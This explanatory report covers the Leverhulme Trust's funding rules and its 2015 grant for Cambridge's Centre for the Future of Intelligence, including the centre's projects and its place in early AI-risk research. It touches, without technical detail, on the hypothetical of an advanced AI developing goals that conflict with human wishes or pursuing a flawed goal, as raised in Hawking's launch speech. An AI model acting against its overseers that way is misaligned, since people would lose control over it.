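# The Leverhulme Trust as a funder of research on the future of artificial intelligence

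## What is the Leverhulme Trust, and how does it choose what to fund?

The Leverhulme Trust is a British charity that funds research and education in almost every academic discipline except medicine. It derives from the will of William Lever, the soap manufacturer who became the first Viscount Leverhulme and died in 1925. It gives away about £120 million a year, mostly to universities in the UK. In December 2015 the Trust awarded up to £10 million for a centre at Cambridge on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2025 it made a similar award to Durham for a centre on life with algorithms. It had not asked for proposals about AI on either occasion.

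### The bequest

Lever made his fortune from household brands such as Sunlight Soap and Lux. Some of the palm oil for his soap came from the Belgian Congo, where his company held large concessions from 1911 and relied on forced labour, as the historian Jules Marchal documented in *Lord Leverhulme's Ghosts*. Unilever, the company's successor, is paying for independent research on Lever's later business in the Congo and the Solomon Islands, according to the Leverhulme Trade Charities Trust's *History*.

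Lever's will put some of his shares in Lever Brothers into trust. Part of the income was to help certain trade charities for pharmacists, grocers, commercial travellers and their families. The rest was for "scholarships for such purposes of research and education" as the trustees might decide, in wording repeated in the Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024*. In 1930 Lever Brothers merged with the Dutch company Margarine Unie to form Unilever, and the trust's shares became Unilever shares.

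The two purposes shared one trust until November 1983, when the High Court approved a separation. The trade charities went to a sister body, the Leverhulme Trade Charities Trust, with its own block of shares, and the Leverhulme Trust has since dealt only with research and education. In November 2014 the trustees set up a charitable incorporated organisation, and at the end of that year they moved all the assets into it. The purposes stayed substantially the same. The charity's entry in the Charity Commission's public register, *The Leverhulme Trust*, gives them as "scholarships and other similar support for education and research". This wording doesn't specify a subject and is broad enough to cover both a violin student's bursary and a ten-year research centre.

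### Who decides

Ten unpaid trustees make the final funding decisions and meet four times a year. At least five worked for Unilever. Alan Jope, the chair, was its chief executive from 2019 to 2023, according to Shamita Harsh in *Former CEO of Unilever appointed Chair of Business School Advisory Board*. Graeme Pitkethly was its chief financial officer until the end of 2023. Keith Weed, the former chief marketing officer, spent nine years on the executive board, according to Campaign's *Keith Weed*. Sue Garrard led the company's sustainability planning, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, and Mhairi McEwan worked there in marketing earlier in her career, according to The Marketing Academy's *Mhairi McEwan*. Keith Gull, a Fellow of the Royal Society, is the only professor in the list of trustees.

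The Trust employs its staff jointly with a Unilever subsidiary, and senior staff can receive Unilever shares whose release depends on the company's financial results over three years. The accounts describe no role for Unilever in choosing grants. But the board that approves the largest grants has more experience of consumer goods than of research, so a proposal has to make sense to board members as well as to specialists.

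Academics do most of the screening. The director, Anna Vignoles, is a professor and runs the Trust with a staff of about 19. A Research Awards Advisory Committee of twelve scholars has delegated power to make awards to individuals, such as early career and research fellowships. Its schemes accounted for £23.1 million of the £120.3 million that the Trust granted in 2024. A separate panel of about 40 paid academic specialists advises mainly on outline applications, and outside scholars review the proposals. The trustees use these reviews to make their decisions. In 2024 the Trust received 3,858 applications and made 661 grants, or about one for every six applications. It says most of its schemes have a success rate between 15% and 35%.

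### What the Trust looks for

The Trust judges proposals on four criteria:

- Originality: the research does more than develop a single discipline by increments.
- Importance: the work will enable further research or enquiry.
- Significance: it has relevance outside a single field and can excite people in other disciplines.
- Merit: the design and methods are good, and the researchers and their institution are suited to the task.

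A proposal that matters only to one discipline is therefore at a disadvantage on two of the four criteria. The Trust also particularly welcomes applications that express a personal vision or curiosity, take appropriate risks, depart from established ways of working and cross disciplinary boundaries. The University of Manchester's *Leverhulme Trust*, a guide for the university's staff, describes the Trust as a funder of higher-risk projects that would struggle to find money elsewhere because of the risk. The Trust grades the final report on every grant, but it sets no targets for the grades and its accounts give no failure rate, so it is hard to tell how much risk it actually takes.

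The Trust's main exclusion is medical research. Its constitution doesn't require this, but the trustees choose not to fund medicine because other funders already spend heavily on it. The exclusion covers research on disease, illness and disability in humans and animals, as well as research meant to inform clinical practice. According to the University of Worcester's *The Leverhulme Trust*, the Trust also rejects policy-driven research whose main aim is to assemble an evidence base. This exclusion gets less attention but matters more for AI research. A team that wants to study how machine learning changes human judgement is eligible, but one that mainly wants to compile evidence for a regulator probably isn't.

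Within those limits, the Trust works in responsive mode, meaning that applicants choose the topic and the Trust sets no theme. Its outgoing chairman, Niall FitzGerald, defended this approach in its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2023* (2023), arguing that academics are best placed to identify the frontiers of knowledge. The largest scheme, Research Project Grants, offers up to £500,000 for up to five years of research on any eligible topic, and accounted for 41% of the Trust's funding in 2024.

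### The endowment and the spending rule

The Trust raises no money from the public and is funded by its investments. According to its 2024 accounts, the latest on the Charity Commission's register in May 2026, these were worth £4,332 million at the end of 2024, of which £2,134 million, or 49%, was in Unilever shares. An outside firm, Partners Capital, manages the remaining £2,198 million across a wide range of assets. Unilever dividends supplied £68.9 million, or 66%, of the £103.7 million that the investments paid in 2024. The Trust neither bought nor sold any Unilever shares in 2023 or 2024.

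Each year the trustees withdraw 3% of the average value of the investments over the past five years. The year-end values from 2020 to 2024 were roughly £3.84, £3.89, £3.87, £3.76 and £4.33 billion, which average £3,938 million. Hence

3% × £3,938 million ≈ £118 million.

The trustees have rounded this to a planned average of £120 million a year for the next five years. They aim for a long-run return of at least 7%, so that about 4% is left to keep up with inflation after the 3% withdrawal.

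The averaging matters because so much of the Trust's money is invested in one company, Unilever. At the end of 2024, a 10% fall in Unilever's share price would have cut the value of the Trust's investments by £213 million. Only a fifth of that loss would enter the five-year average in the first year, so the withdrawal would drop by about £1.3 million. If the price stayed down for five years, the drop would grow to about £6.4 million, still a small part of the budget. The Trust can therefore promise a university ten years of funding without much worry about a market slump.

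Actual grants vary more than the rule suggests, partly because the Trust records a multi-year grant in full in the year it makes the award. Ten years of support for a research centre therefore appears in a single year's accounts. Annual spending ranged from £92 million in 2020 to £138 million in 2021, when the Trust awarded a batch of centres.

### The Research Centres scheme

Both large AI awards came from the Leverhulme Research Centres scheme, an occasional competition for university centres. A winner receives up to £10 million over up to ten years, twenty times the maximum project grant. The Trust wants centres that could establish or reshape a field of study and change how people understand a significant contemporary topic. *Picking Winners* (2015), written by the person who ran one university's internal selection for the first round, describes the Trust as seeking "the research equivalent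 of the Holy Grail".

Each university may lead only one bid, so teams first compete within their own university. For the 2021 round, the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres* called for a five-page description from each would-be director, from which an internal panel would pick one. The University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026) says each team should draw on at least three of the university's four faculties and school. The Trust never sees the ideas rejected at this stage, and no public record shows how many of them concerned AI.

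A centre must not duplicate existing work on a comparable scale at another university centre or one funded by the government's research councils. *Restricted Call*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, adds that each bid needs a named director who will provide intellectual leadership and be responsible for delivery. Applicants must also show that a large centre would achieve substantially more than smaller projects on the same subject.

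Winning a centre is expensive for the host university. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) describes the costs, based on earlier calls. The grant can pay for someone to take over the teaching of a director or theme leader, but only up to a third of a full-time post over three years, even though the centre may run for ten. It doesn't cover other senior researchers' time, which the university has to donate. Successful hosts have also offered matching support, and Glasgow suggests funding one doctoral student for each £1 million of grant, or ten for a full-sized centre. It lists fee waivers for international students, cheaper use of facilities and administrative time as other possible contributions. Glasgow's departments must agree in advance to budgets that the grant doesn't fully cover. A government fund for charity-financed research covers some university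 overheads, but a poor university, or one that doubts the value of the topic, has good reason not to apply.

Each centre reports to the Trust every year and again at the end, when the Trust compares the results with the ambitions of the original bid and looks closely at publications. Every centre also has a review after five years. The accounts give no criteria for this review, but they show that the trustees count the whole ten-year sum as owed from the start, because they do not regard the review as a performance condition that would prevent this. This weakly suggests that they expect centres to pass.

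The Leverhulme Trust has held four rounds of funding for centres so far. In its January newsletter, the Leverhulme Trust (2016) announced the four winners of the 2015 round: the Cambridge centre on AI, and centres for forensic science at Dundee, materials design at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. The Trust had funded ten centres before the latest competition, so the 2018 and 2021 rounds produced six more, including Oxford's centre for demographic science. The round that opened in 2024 led to three awards in March 2025, on how humanity can adapt to space, on slavery in war and on human life with AI. The Trust has therefore funded thirteen centres in a decade, at a total cost of at most £130 million, which is little more than it awards in grants in one year.

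Responsive mode has not always been completely neutral between disciplines. Before the 2018 round, the journalist Beckie Smith discussed the competition with Gordon Marshall, then the Trust's director, and reported that centres could take up any subject. Research Professional News likewise reported that the 2024 round had no thematic restrictions. But the Trust asked for bids "strongly led by the Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences" in the text of the 2024 call, which Bournemouth University circulated to its staff. Both descriptions can be true, since the Trust left the topic open but narrowed who could credibly lead a bid. The Trust plans no disciplinary restrictions for the next round, in 2027, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*.

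### What the rules mean for AI

The Trust has no AI programme, no dedicated AI budget and no stated position on which questions about AI matter most. It funds AI research when a bid for it beats bids on other subjects. In the centres competition, an AI proposal must first beat other ideas at its own university, then beat the bids chosen by other universities.

Research on the future of AI suits the trust's criteria. In his foreword to the 2024 report, Jope used AI as his example of a field shaped by several disciplines, naming philosophy, linguistics and psychology alongside computer science. He argued that debates about living with AI also need politics, sociology, economics and law. As chair, he may be sympathetic to such bids, but that does not mean any money is reserved for them. The rules also favour a broad centre that brings philosophers and computer scientists together over a technical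 group that wants to make one class of models safer. The technical group would have trouble showing significance beyond its field, and in 2024 it would also have had to contend with the call for leadership from the humanities and social sciences.

Timing is also a constraint, because the centres competition runs only when the Trust announces it. Smaller grants and fellowships are open to AI researchers in most years. A group that thought of an AI centre in the summer of 2021, just after the deadline for that year's outline bids, had to wait until February 2024 for the next call, which came more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

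## How did the Trust come to fund a centre on the future of AI in 2015?

The first centres competition came at a lucky moment for people who studied the risks of advanced AI. The Trust announced it on 10 December 2014, according to *Picking Winners*. Just over three weeks later, AI researchers, philosophers and technology executives met in Puerto Rico to discuss what AI might do to the world. Ten days after the meeting ended, news came that Elon Musk was giving $10 million for research on the subject. The Trust's call had nothing to do with AI, but a group at Cambridge used it to win ten years of funding for a field whose grants were usually much shorter.

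### A field with few jobs

*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, lists only five organisations working on these risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. GiveWell had no figures for the other three, which were new and included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that studies threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. GiveWell also found that people with real expertise in machine learning did very little of the work.

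Some grants were very small. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced two awards to a small research project, of $8,700 and $49,310. Together they paid for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

The Puerto Rico conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, organised it with help from CSER. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and both organisations, provided funding. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing anyone's talk without permission. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, legal liability and the arrival of human-level AI. Another session was about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves far beyond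 human ability, was science or fiction.

The conference produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for work to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind signed the letter, as did research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. GiveWell thought the letter mattered because mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to these risks before. But it wasn't sure how many signatories supported research on losing control of advanced AI, since the letter covered many other issues.

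Most of the people who would lead the Leverhulme centre attended the conference. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave one of the opening talks. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Musk both spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, sat on that session's panel. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attended from Cambridge. The team that applied to the Trust therefore already knew each other and had helped to write, or at least discuss, the field's agenda.

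Musk, an adviser to CSER, gave his $10 million to FLI to hand out as grants. CSER (2015) announced on 15 January that most of it would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI planned to award about $6 million in a first round. According to Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that followed the process closely, FLI had to pay out $2 million a year for three years, and projects could last one, two or three years. Finalists heard that bids under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure on budgets had led some strong teams to withdraw.

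It also thought the good proposals deserved more money than was available, and added $1,186,000. In July 2015 FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million in total (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The applicants had asked for nearly $100 million. The biggest grant, £1 million, went to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER for a joint centre, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). If that was worth about $1.5 million, the other 36 teams got an average of roughly $150,000 each.

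### The Cambridge bid

The Trust published a call in its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) for "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that could create a step-change in a field. It expected each centre to draw on several disciplines, perhaps in new combinations.

Applicants weren't sure what the Trust wanted. One academic asked the research officer who wrote *Picking Winners* to explain "disruptive thinking", so the officer phoned the Trust. The question surprised the staff, who said the phrase meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work. Another academic asked whether the Trust would like a "hub and spoke" model, with one lead university and several partners. Cambridge eventually proposed this model. The officer's university had ten proposals for its single place in the competition.

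The Cambridge proposal took shape at CSER, whose executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to develop it (University of Cambridge, 2015). The university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) was also closely involved. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) traces the proposal to both centres, and Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* credits both with "pivotal roles". Price said that a bid combining four universities and so many disciplines could not have come together without CRASSH's "vision and expertise". It's not clear how the two centres divided the work.

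CRASSH had taken an early interest in the subject. In January 2015 it published a post about the open letter, arguing that technical experts, lawyers, economists, policymakers and philosophers needed to work on AI together and that the public should have a voice too. The proposed centre took much the same approach. The backing of a humanities centre probably also helped with the Trust, which wants research to matter outside its own field and might have found CSER too specialised on its own.

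Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, became director of the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning. CFI also had partner groups, called spokes, at three other universities. Bostrom led the one at Oxford, Shanahan the one at Imperial and Russell the one at Berkeley.

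The spokes gave the bid some famous names and may also have helped overcome the Trust's reluctance to pay for a copy of an existing centre. The most obvious existing centre was Bostrom's institute, which Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes as the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Including Bostrom in the bid made it easier to present CFI as expanding the field rather than competing with his institute.

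### The award

Cambridge announced the grant on 3 December 2015. There were three other winners. Sue Black at Dundee wanted to repair forensic science, which she described as in crisis, and Andrew Cooper at Liverpool wanted to combine chemistry with computer science to design materials atom by atom. David Beerling's centre at Sheffield would work on climate change mitigation. The AI centre differed from these because its field barely existed. In its January 2016 newsletter, the Leverhulme Trust said that CFI would develop "a new interdisciplinary research field" on AI's long-term impacts. Bostrom was thrilled that the Trust was supporting what he called a "fledgling field".

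The Trust said very little about why it had picked AI. Its director, Gordon Marshall, called the awards a "vote-of-confidence" in British researchers at a time when money for scholarly inquiry was tight. The same statement appears in Trinity College's announcement and the University of Dundee's *£10m award to establish Leverhulme Centre for Forensic Science at Dundee*, and it would have suited any four winners. So the trustees may simply have liked the bid. There's no good evidence that they had come to a view about the dangers of AI or were trying to help the people who had met in Puerto Rico.

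The £10 million grant was large for the Trust but not enormous. The Trust awarded £110 million in 2015, so CFI accounted for about 9%. Cambridge's description of the grant as "unprecedented" was a bit generous, because three other universities won the same amount in the same competition. At the last board meeting of the year, the trustees approved £70 million of awards, of which the four centres made up as much as £40 million. They also gave 59 arts organisations, including the Royal Academy of Music and English National Ballet, a total of £10 million for bursaries and teaching, the same amount that CFI received.

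The 9% figure should be read with care because the £10 million was a maximum spread over ten years. That is at most about £1 million a year, less than 1% of what the Trust awarded in 2015. It was also a big year for the Trust, whose total spending had been £54.2 million in 2013 and £84.9 million in 2014, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE LEVERHULME TRUST*.

### Ten years of money

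At the exchange rate of the time, £10 million was about $15 million, 50% more than Musk's gift. But the first round of grants from Musk's gift alone paid out $2 million a year, compared with about $1.5 million a year for CFI. Most of the projects in that round were due to start by September 2015, two months after FLI chose them, while CFI did not expect most of its researchers to start until April 2017, sixteen months after its award.

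Musk chose the subject of the research his gift would fund, and FLI spread the money over dozens of teams around the world, mainly for technical work. The Trust instead let applicants choose the subject and put all the money into one centre, where philosophers and social scientists would work with computer scientists. An engineer with a good idea for making AI systems more reliable was better off applying to FLI, but the Trust's money was probably worth more to a philosopher who hoped to spend a career on the future of AI.

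Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, stressed this last point. He thought one of the most important things CFI could do was to make the area one where talented people could expect lasting careers. The grant would pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, Berkeley and elsewhere. The first priority was to hire an executive director, who would start in October 2016. CFI would also try to raise longer-lasting funding on top of the grant.

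Ten posts was a lot for a field this small. CFI's share of the Trust's money was about $1.5 million a year, more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's revenue in 2014, although CFI had to divide it between four universities. Ten years of funding for the centre did not mean ten years of funding for each researcher. CFI planned its first projects as a three-year phase, as long as the longest of Musk's grants, but when that phase ended the centre could start new projects without first having to find another funder.

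### Two centres at Cambridge

CFI was separate from CSER, but the two centres expected to work closely together and shared people. Price had co-founded CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER, had helped to develop the CFI proposal, and with Bostrom led the joint Oxford-Cambridge centre funded by FLI. Money from the Trust and from Musk therefore reached some of the same people within six months of each other.

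CSER looked at many threats to humanity, including climate change, disease and war, and its interest in AI was mainly in catastrophe and superintelligence. CFI studied only AI but covered a wider range of questions about it. Ó hÉigeartaigh said these would include nearer problems such as autonomous weapons, as well as different kinds of intelligence and the responsible development of technology.

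Descriptions of CFI differed slightly in how much they emphasised long-term safety. Writing for FLI's readers, many of whom cared most about advanced AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh put its "long-term safe and beneficial development" at the centre's core. The university's press release described a broader focus on opportunities and challenges, both short and long term. By the time of the launch, the University of Cambridge (2016) was presenting CFI as the first centre of its kind to examine risks and benefits over both periods. These descriptions are compatible, but a centre with such a wide remit could easily drift away from the catastrophic risks that had inspired the bid, and the announcements did not reserve any of the money for them. Both centres later became part of the same Cambridge institute, the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

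### The opening and Hawking's speech

CFI opened on 19 October 2016 with seven initial projects. It was based in Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, an unusual place for a centre on AI. Ghahramani introduced the main speaker, the physicist Stephen Hawking. Margaret Boden, an AI pioneer on the centre's advisory board, also spoke. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* quotes her warning that AI has limitations which "present grave dangers given uncritical use". She was worried about people trusting AI too much, a concern that applies to fairly weak systems.

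Hawking was more concerned with very strong AI systems. In *LCFI Launch*, Hawking (2016) argued that there is no deep difference between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, so computers can in theory match human intelligence, and he added that they can exceed it. The claim that they can exceed it needs more support than he gave, since matching a brain doesn't automatically mean beating one. The university's article on the launch supplied that support by pointing out that machines don't share the brain's limited memory and slow biochemistry.

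He then said that AI might help undo the damage industrialisation had done to nature, and that people would surely aim to use it to end disease and poverty. He warned that it could also bring powerful autonomous weapons, economic disruption and new ways for a few people to oppress the many, and that it might one day develop a will of its own that conflicted with ours.

Most of these dangers don't require a machine smarter than a person, but the last one probably does. Hawking described that danger differently from Bostrom and Russell, who led two of the centre's spokes. As GiveWell explained their argument, the main danger is that people will give a powerful system a flawed goal and it will pursue exactly that goal. The system wouldn't need to develop a will of its own. Hawking's version is easier to grasp in a short speech, but researchers would study the two problems differently.

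He concluded that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. He also said that he and a few others had called in 2014 for more research, and that he was glad someone had listened.

People often confuse the conclusion of Hawking's speech at the centre's 2016 launch with an earlier quotation. Cambridge's announcement of the grant in December 2015 quoted him as saying that human-level AI was "likely to be either the best or worst thing" to happen to humanity, so there was "huge value in getting it right". A University of Cambridge fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, dates those words to the launch, but they are not in the transcript of the speech. The earlier version is more cautious, because Hawking dropped the word "likely" in the speech.

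## What did the Cambridge grant pay for?

CFI divided its work into small research projects, each led by a senior academic, usually with one or two postdoctoral researchers. Price described ten of them in an undated article for the European Philosophy of Science Association. Some were technical, such as work on aligning AI with human values, and others were in the humanities and social sciences. He called the projects the "root structure" of a new community, because each would draw in researchers from another field.

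Neither CFI nor Cambridge seems to have published staff numbers or spending by project or programme. An equal split of £1 million a year between ten projects would have given each about £100,000, roughly enough for one or two junior posts. The actual split may have been very uneven.

### From projects to programmes

*'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (The Long and Short, 2016) lists four of the seven launch projects: science and value, responsible innovation, autonomous weapons, and trust and transparency. Early projects also covered kinds of intelligence, value alignment, and agents and persons. The value alignment project looked for ways to stop AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values. The agents and persons project studied, among other things, what we can learn from companies and nations about agents that aren't human.

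Most of these projects now sit in an archive, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects*. Three of the project leaders listed there, Anna Alexandrova, David Runciman and Stephen John, served from 2016 to March 2020. That is three years after CFI expected most of its researchers to start, so the first phase probably ran to plan. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has since grouped its work into five programmes:

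- Futures and Responsibility: how to make the long-term development of AI safe and beneficial.
- Trust and Society: how AI affects fairness, accountability and democracy today.
- Kinds of Intelligence: how the minds of machines, humans and other animals compare.
- Narratives and Justice: how culture shapes the way people see and build AI, and who loses out as a result.
- Innovation and Praxis: how to design AI well, and how to use it in creative work.

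Some of the later programmes seem to continue early projects. Kinds of Intelligence kept its name, and Trust and Society covers many of the same topics as the old projects on transparency and democracy. The work on responsible innovation and on forecasting AI breakthroughs fits best under Futures and Responsibility. No programme focuses mainly on value alignment, which was the early project closest to technical safety research.

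### The missing Oxford spoke

Older descriptions of CFI, such as the one on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, name the Oxford Martin School as a partner, but the University of Cambridge fundraising page lists only Imperial and Berkeley.

The most likely reason is that the Oxford group, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), no longer exists. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that in 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg doesn't say when FHI's involvement in CFI ended. It may have declined before the closure, since Andrew Snyder-Beattie, an FHI researcher, held a role at CFI only until 2019.

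### Testing AI like an animal

The best-documented product of the grant is a kind of video game for testing AI. Researchers at Imperial, Cambridge and the Polytechnic University of Valencia built it to find out whether AI systems have the common sense of animals. An AI system that wins at Go has usually trained on the same game, so its win is little evidence of how it would handle a new problem. Psychologists who study animals similarly worry that a rat or crow might pass a test by some trick, and they have spent a century designing experiments to rule that out.

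In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) put a ball-shaped agent in a walled arena with food, ramps, barriers and boxes. The agent receives only pixels and its own speed as input. It can roll forwards or backwards and turn, and it earns points by reaching food. In one demonstration, an agent trained on simple two-by-two mazes solved 99% of them but only 41% of circular ones. A second agent, trained among randomly placed walls, solved 64% of the two-by-two mazes and 39% of the circular ones. The more varied training made scores steadier across maze types, but no higher on any of them.

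In 2019 the group turned the game into a contest, the Animal-AI Olympics. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes how 60 teams spent four months training agents for 900 secret tests (300 tasks in three versions each). The teams could build any practice arenas they liked, but when they submitted an agent they learned only how many tests it had passed. For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that steered towards the colours of food and away from the colours of punishments.

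| Type of test | Simple program | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Detours around a barrier | 0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Falling or supported food | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| Food that goes out of sight | 0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |

*Best and average scores cover only the entries that beat the simple program overall.*

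The agents were decent at finding food they could see but bad at almost everything else. On the tests with falling or supported food, the average entry did worse than the simple program. When the organisers watched the agents, they found that many didn't recognise food in the top half of their view, presumably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. The tests were meant to reveal problems like this, which a single overall score would have hidden.

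Beyret and colleagues put human performance at close to 100%, but nobody had properly tested that. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues therefore gave 40 of the tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 (*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, 2022). The children beat a sample of 30 AI agents on most of the tests, with the clearest gaps on detours and hidden objects. The two groups were about equal on basic navigation. Both did badly at tool use, so an agent's failure there isn't strong evidence that it lacks something every child has. They may have struggled partly because it's awkward to use a tool when all you can do is bump into it.

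Researchers still use the game. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023, updated in early 2025), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tested Dreamer-v3, a newer learning algorithm that had set records in Minecraft. They trained it for 25 million steps and let it practise on one version of every task. It would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 contest, behind the top two entries, whose makers had never seen the tests. A standard algorithm called PPO would have come 61st, one place behind an agent that moved at random. But the 2019 winner was a customised version of PPO with 70 million steps of carefully designed training, so the comparison is as much about training as about algorithms. The researchers accept that more training and better practice tasks could raise the scores.

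These results are weak evidence about the AI systems most people now use, because the agents were small programs that learned from scratch inside the game. The group has since moved on to large language models. In 2024 Mecattaf and colleagues put models that can process images into the same arena and found that children still did better. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues, including several CFI researchers, rated test questions on 18 scales according to what is needed to answer them, and used the ratings to build ability profiles of 15 language models. The profiles helped to predict which new questions a model would get right. As in the earlier work, the aim was to measure abilities instead of adding up scores.

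The Trust clearly paid for the start of this work. Crosby and colleagues acknowledge its grant by number and name no other funder, although GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* says the company also supported the contest. The later paper lists many more funders, including CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, a British research council, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the European Union and DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA also funded a two-year CFI project on measuring AI abilities from 2021, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence*. CFI, which began with a project on regulating autonomous weapons, thus accepted military funding, though for research on evaluation, not weapons.

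### Stories about AI

CFI's work on narratives starts from the idea that films, novels and news stories affect what people want from AI and what they fear. For *Scary Robots* (2019), CFI's executive director Stephen Cave worked with Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal to survey 1,078 people chosen to represent the British population. They asked people how they felt about eight common stories about the future of AI, four hopeful and four frightening.

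Only two of the stories caused more excitement than concern: that AI would make life easier and that it would help people live longer. About 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25% thought it meant robots. Many felt they had no control over how AI developed, because companies or governments held the power or because technology would take its course anyway.

The sample was good, but the researchers supplied the stories, so the answers show how people react to a particular scenario, not how often they worry about it in daily life. The survey also came well before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used an AI system they could talk to, so it's best read as a record of British opinion at that time.

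The researchers then extended their work beyond Britain with money from a different funder. According to the University of Cambridge's English faculty, the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave Dihal and her colleague Sarah Dillon a major grant for Global AI Narratives, a CFI project on how different cultures understand AI. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, has also paid for work that CFI shares with a centre at the University of Bonn. The Trust paid for the centre that hosted these projects, which probably made the other grants easier to win, but it did not fund all of CFI's cultural research.

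### Governance and long-term risk

Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) is a joint programme of CFI and CSER. Its work is the closest to what the people in Puerto Rico had wanted. AI:FAR's *Research themes* says the programme now concentrates on the impacts, evaluation and governance of powerful general-purpose AI.

One of its larger efforts was a 2020 report on how outsiders can check what AI developers say about their systems. A company might promise that its model is safe or protects users' privacy, but a regulator or customer usually can't tell whether that's true. Haydn Belfield, Shahar Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh from Cambridge worked on the report with nearly 60 authors from about 30 organisations, including OpenAI. They proposed ten mechanisms. Some were institutional, such as independent audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and a shared record of AI incidents. Others were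 technical, such as logs that an auditor can inspect and better ways to measure how much computing power a project uses.

The report didn't test whether any of these ideas work. Its value was that it got people from companies and universities to agree on a list of practical steps when such checks were still rare. Several of the ideas, especially audits, are now a normal part of the debate about AI regulation, but so many people were recommending them that it's hard to tell how much influence CFI had.

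In other AI:FAR research, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone tried to identify milestones that would suggest a breakthrough in AI was close, so that governments could react before it arrived. Another team matched safety problems, such as systems that fail under attack, to the types of AI most likely to have them. Because the programme belongs to two centres and its website gives no budget, it is unclear how much of this work the Trust paid for.

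CFI has also had some influence on government. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI's research with getting AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a new advisory body for the British government. Universities have an incentive to exaggerate their influence, but Cora Govett, a senior civil servant, backed up part of this claim, saying that Cave "heavily shaped" the body's early programme. The government renamed the body in 2024 and changed its role.

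### Was this AI safety funding?

Ó hÉigeartaigh had once put long-term safety at CFI's core, but the centre's later descriptions only partly reflect that emphasis. The Cambridge fundraising page lists topics including feminist AI, consciousness, automated warfare, injustice, democracy and the natural environment. It mentions long-term risks in general terms, but doesn't list value alignment or the loss of human control over AI.

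The whole £10 million shouldn't be counted as spending on AI safety, because only one of the five later programmes is mainly about long-term safety. If CFI had divided the Trust's money equally between the five, that programme would have received about £2 million over ten years. This figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out the early value alignment project and any safety benefits from the other four programmes. For comparison, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in a single grant in 2018, according to Sandberg.

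CFI's leaders saw value in this breadth. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against dividing people who worry about today's AI from those who worry about tomorrow's, because the problems are connected. Auditing a system that screens job applicants is very different from auditing one that could help design a weapon, but both require access to the developer, people who know what to look for and a regulator willing to act. Institutions that learn on the easier cases should be better prepared for the harder ones. Price's "root structure" was another reason for breadth, since CFI wanted to involve literary scholars and political theorists, who were unlikely to join a centre that worked only on superintelligence.

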